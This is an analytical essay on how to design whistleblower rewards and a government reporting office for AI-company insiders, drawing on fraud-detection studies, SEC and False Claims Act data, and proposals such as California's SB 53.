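a × B + s × M > q × L

On the left, a is the chance that the report averts harm, B is the value the employee places on averting it, s is the chance of a reward, and M is the size of the reward. On the right, q is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would cause.

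### What a reward would have to cover

Suppose that L is $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms, and that q is 30%:

expected loss = 30% × $2,000,000 = $600,000

Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how often AI companies retaliate. A cautious person would also want more than $600,000 to accept a 30% chance of losing most of what their family owns.

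California's SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million and gives whistleblowers no share of it. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a successful case, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If California paid 30% of its maximum fine, the reward would be $300,000, which is half the expected loss even if the employee were certain to receive it. If California copied the SEC's rules exactly, the reward would be zero, because the SEC pays only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million.

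Larger penalties would change the result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for some breaches. Thirty days at the maximum would come to $30 million, and 30% of that is $9 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of receiving that $9 million would be worth $900,000.

Without a reward, the employee's concern for other people has to outweigh the risk. If the report has a 20% chance of averting harm, B must be more than $3 million. An employee who thinks a model could kill people may well value preventing that at more than this, although few would put it in dollars. With B at $3 million, a more competent regulator that raised the chance of averting harm from 20% to 30% would be worth $300,000 to the employee, as much as a guaranteed 30% share of California's maximum fine.

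### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, found that money motivated only a minority of the whistleblowers it covered. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit in Washington. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Each took about 90 minutes to three hours to research, mostly from interviews and news reports. Beri and Baker recorded 58 details of each case, including who the whistleblower was, whom they told, what drove them and what happened to them. They left an entry blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

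Moral concern played a part in nearly every case, but it was rarely the only motive. At least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Money may have been the sole motive for one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. However, only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the study provides little evidence about how more people would act if a reward were available.

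Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%. Of the four who sought anonymity, two later lost it. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43%, and at least 40% had doubted anyone would act on their reports.

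The study cannot show how often whistleblowing works, because the researchers included only people whose reports succeeded. Famous cases are also unusual in other ways, which the researchers think helps explain why so few people sought anonymity. By contrast, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that in 45% of the frauds employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name.

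Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would handle reports about AI. It should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties should be high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law. The law should forbid retaliation, and people who face threats of violence should get witness protection. The office should accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure its computers against anyone trying to identify the sender. It needs enough staff and money to process the reports it receives. It should publicise itself, including through compulsory training in companies, and build trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders. It should also advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

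Most of this is sensible, but the case for rewards rests mainly on other research. Some campaigners also leave rewards out. For example, Ganz and Koch's July 2026 guide to AI whistleblower laws covers lost shares, visas and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate, but does not propose paying for tips.

### How fraud comes to light

Tips expose more known workplace frauds than any other method. They uncovered 43% of the cases in *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Internal audit came second with 14%. Tips again accounted for 43% in the 2026 edition, which covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

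Campaigners can make whistleblowers look more effective than these figures justify. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But in the 2024 study only 52% of tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 22% of the frauds, still more than internal audit did. The difference matters for AI because no customer or supplier is likely to notice that a company has tested an unreleased model without monitoring.

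Dyck and colleagues studied larger frauds, using 216 cases of alleged fraud at big American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. The researchers credited whoever started the exposure. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower. The 17% figure could be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off journalists in some cases.

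The results also suggest which laws encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive a lot of public money, so their staff are more likely to qualify. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries. They found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection from retaliation affected employees' reporting.

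Giving auditors a duty to look for fraud may have worked better than protecting whistleblowers. In October 2002 a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had just frightened the profession, so the standard may not explain all of the increase. Still, the result fits Braithwaite's view that the law should require a compliance director to speak up, not just permit it.

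Whistleblowing can also work when reports stay inside the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. The researchers' post on an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reported that a company whose staff used the system substantially more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

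Many internal reports may therefore mean that staff trust the channel, not that the company has more misconduct. But the study found only a correlation. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and companies with weaker governance did use their reporting systems less.

All these studies concern fraud or other ordinary misconduct, which usually leaves records and often a victim who has lost money. An unsafe test that causes no harm may leave neither. The studies give good reason to think that insiders notice things other people miss, but they do not measure how often insiders' warnings prevent accidents.

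### What rewards change

Companies worry that rewards will lead staff to send false or hasty reports in the hope of a payment, or to go straight to the government instead of giving managers a chance to fix the problem. Bigus and Momsen (2023) surveyed the economic research in *Whistleblowing* and found that in theory rewards make people more willing to expose misconduct, but may also have unwanted side effects.

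*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) is the best test of the critics' worries. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012, a period when three appeals court rulings raised the potential rewards in some parts of the United States but not in others. Because where the rewards rose did not depend on how much fraud each area had, comparing the two groups is almost like running an experiment.

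Larger rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and both the share of cases it joined and the share that settled rose by about 3%. The extra lawsuits were therefore probably not mostly worthless, since the department should have dismissed worthless ones quickly. Companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial, but the government had less reason to join them. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported inside the company did not fall.

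The SEC's programme gives staff a reason to keep using internal channels, since the SEC may increase a whistleblower's award if they reported internally first. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015) found that companies that had lobbied against the SEC's rewards had weaker internal compliance programmes and less independent reporting channels than companies that had not. Some of the strongest objectors therefore had less to lose if staff bypassed those channels.

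Whistleblower rewards can prevent fraud as well as expose it. The SEC's programme began in 2011 and applied to every listed company at once, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee used differences in state law to create one. Some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, including fraud at companies in which state pension funds had invested, so the SEC's programme changed less for those companies. Among companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, the estimated probability of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others.

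That estimate is based on warning signs in the companies' accounts rather than proven frauds, so some managers may have learned to make their accounts look normal without committing less fraud. But Berger and Lee found that state laws with larger rewards had a stronger deterrent effect, as one would expect if the rewards were responsible. They did not measure what the programme cost.

Beri and Baker also argue that punishing companies because of false tips weakens the law, since a company that expects a fine whatever it does has no reason to obey. False tips that the office rejects do little harm to compliance, but they take up staff time. In the 2025 financial year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people. It also barred five people for repeatedly making frivolous award claims.

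There is much less evidence on hasty reports. A fraud investigator can check whether an invoice was false, but an AI researcher who sees a worrying test result may need weeks to find out whether the model or the test was at fault. A reward for original information could tempt that researcher to report before a colleague does. It could also encourage the researcher to wait, because a longer violation may bring a larger penalty and a larger reward. The SEC tries to prevent such waiting by paying less to people who delay without good reason, and it reduced eight awards on those grounds in 2025.

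A more basic problem with tying rewards to fines is that valuable warnings about AI may earn nothing. There is no fine to share if the danger an employee reports breaks no law, and there may be none if the company fixes the fault in time, which is the best outcome. Congress could instead provide a fixed payment for any warning that leads to an important correction. The SEC pays its awards from a fund of past penalties, which held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. A new AI office would need money from elsewhere until it had collected some fines.

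### Whether the money is enough

Rewards under the False Claims Act seem to cover most whistleblowers' losses. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year (8.6%) lower, and their expected reward was about $140,000. The researchers estimated income from typical earnings in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a high salary but did not move would appear to have lost nothing.

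The same percentage costs far more at an AI company. For an Anthropic engineer earning the median $557,000, 8.6% is about $48,000 a year. A reward of $140,000 would cover that for less than three years, compared with more than 21 years for the average whistleblower in the study, and it would not replace cancelled shares.

Employees also cannot know what they will receive. The SEC paid more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year. The year before, it paid over $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared $98 million (Arnold & Porter, 2024). It refused awards to 275 people in 2025, so only about 15% of those whose claims it decided that year received anything. Some of those refused had no real connection to the case, and an insider with good documents would have better odds. But one whistleblower whose help saved the SEC significant staff time received nothing because the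 agency had not collected any money from the offender.

A reward programme can also exist but rarely pay anyone. The SEC's earlier scheme, which Congress created in 1988 for tips about insider trading, made seven payments totalling $159,537 over about two decades.

### From tip to investigation

If the engineer who discovered that OpenAI had tested a model without monitoring reported it to a government office, the office would first have to record the report and give the engineer a safe way to answer questions. EU law requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days. This acknowledgement matters because Ganz and Koch describe the belief that nobody will act as the main reason people do not report.

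Critics say that only 30 to 50 SEC employees sort the tips to decide which deserve attention. Excluding the 12,000 from the two prolific senders, each employee would handle 300 to 500 tips a year, or up to two every working day. The whistleblower law firm Outten & Golden says the agency is also under pressure to do more work with fewer resources, and notes that it has merged field offices and closed some enforcement units. Sorting mistakes can cost whistleblowers their reward, because the SEC does not pay for information that never reached its investigators.

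An AI office would probably receive far fewer reports from insiders, but each would take more skill to judge. If 10,000 people worked at frontier developers and one in a hundred sent a report each year, the office would receive 100. If each report took a specialist two weeks, the total would be 200 weeks of work a year, enough for four or five full-time specialists. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that hiring people with the right skills would be harder than paying for enough staff. The office would also need general staff to separate insiders' reports from public complaints about chatbots' answers.

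The specialist would want to know which model the company tested, what it could do, which safeguards were missing and whether the tests were still running. Reports of ongoing danger should come first. A regulator without this expertise might treat a serious failure as a technical detail, or order a company to stop harmless work. Wilson and colleagues argue that officials know so much less than AI companies partly because government is short of qualified technical staff.

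Protecting the whistleblower's identity becomes harder once the office contacts the company, because a narrow request for records can reveal who reported, just as it can in an internal investigation. The False Claims Act postpones this problem by keeping a lawsuit secret at first, so that the Justice Department can investigate before the company knows. Such secrecy would suit an investigation of an AI company's past breaches, but not a dangerous test in progress, which officials would have to stop at once.

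The engineer can help throughout the investigation. The SEC's recent awards went to people who identified key witnesses and documents, explained complicated transactions and helped officials prepare subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence). In AI, an insider could tell officials which of several similar logs records whether the monitoring was on.

Finally, the office should tell the engineer what it has done. EU law gives authorities three months to provide substantive feedback. Major AI models come out so often that an office using all three months might answer just before the next release. American agencies can be much slower. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. He died by suicide about three years after the investigation ended, during the legal proceedings that followed.

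Ganz and Koch also want agencies to publish how many reports they receive, how long each one takes to handle and what comes of it. Employees could then better estimate the chance that a report will help.

### Which office could do this for AI?

No American agency now has everything it needs to handle whistleblower reports about AI companies. California's Attorney General has a hotline for reports under SB 53 and can take developers to court, but would have to hire or borrow AI specialists. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has specialists but relies on companies to cooperate. The SEC can demand documents and pay rewards, but only in cases about securities law. In Europe, the AI Office has an online reporting tool and the power to require documents from developers.

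Congress could set up a whistleblower office alongside CAISI, with subpoena power and access to the centre's specialists. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American business, and its leaders might not welcome a report that threatened to delay an important model. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for regulatory capture is to send a copy to an outside group, which would be risky when a report contains technical secrets. It would be safer to send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within.

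If the office could receive reports but not compel documents, it would have to ask the company for them. The company could refuse or choose which records to send, and managers would learn from the request that someone had talked. The office would then depend on whatever the employee had copied before reporting, which would push employees to collect more evidence themselves, at the risk of breaking their contracts or triggering the company's security alarms. Employees would also end up holding more trade secrets, so companies that worry about leaks have a reason to prefer an office with subpoena power.

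Employees would notice the weakness too. In the earlier example, where the employee valued averting the harm at $3 million, a fall in the chance of success from 30% to 10% would reduce the value of reporting by $600,000, which equals the entire expected loss from retaliation.

An agency's legal powers help only if it uses them. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies, but after Shane Jones wrote to it about Microsoft's image generator, the agency confirmed only that it had received his letter. Requiring agencies to decide by a deadline whether to investigate, and to give written reasons if they decline, would make it harder for them to set a report aside.

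An office without subpoena power could still pass reports to someone with access, such as the licensed verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Congress could require the verifiers to check any credible report the office sent and to reply by a fixed date. The developer would still pay the verifier, so the office would need its own specialists to judge the reply.
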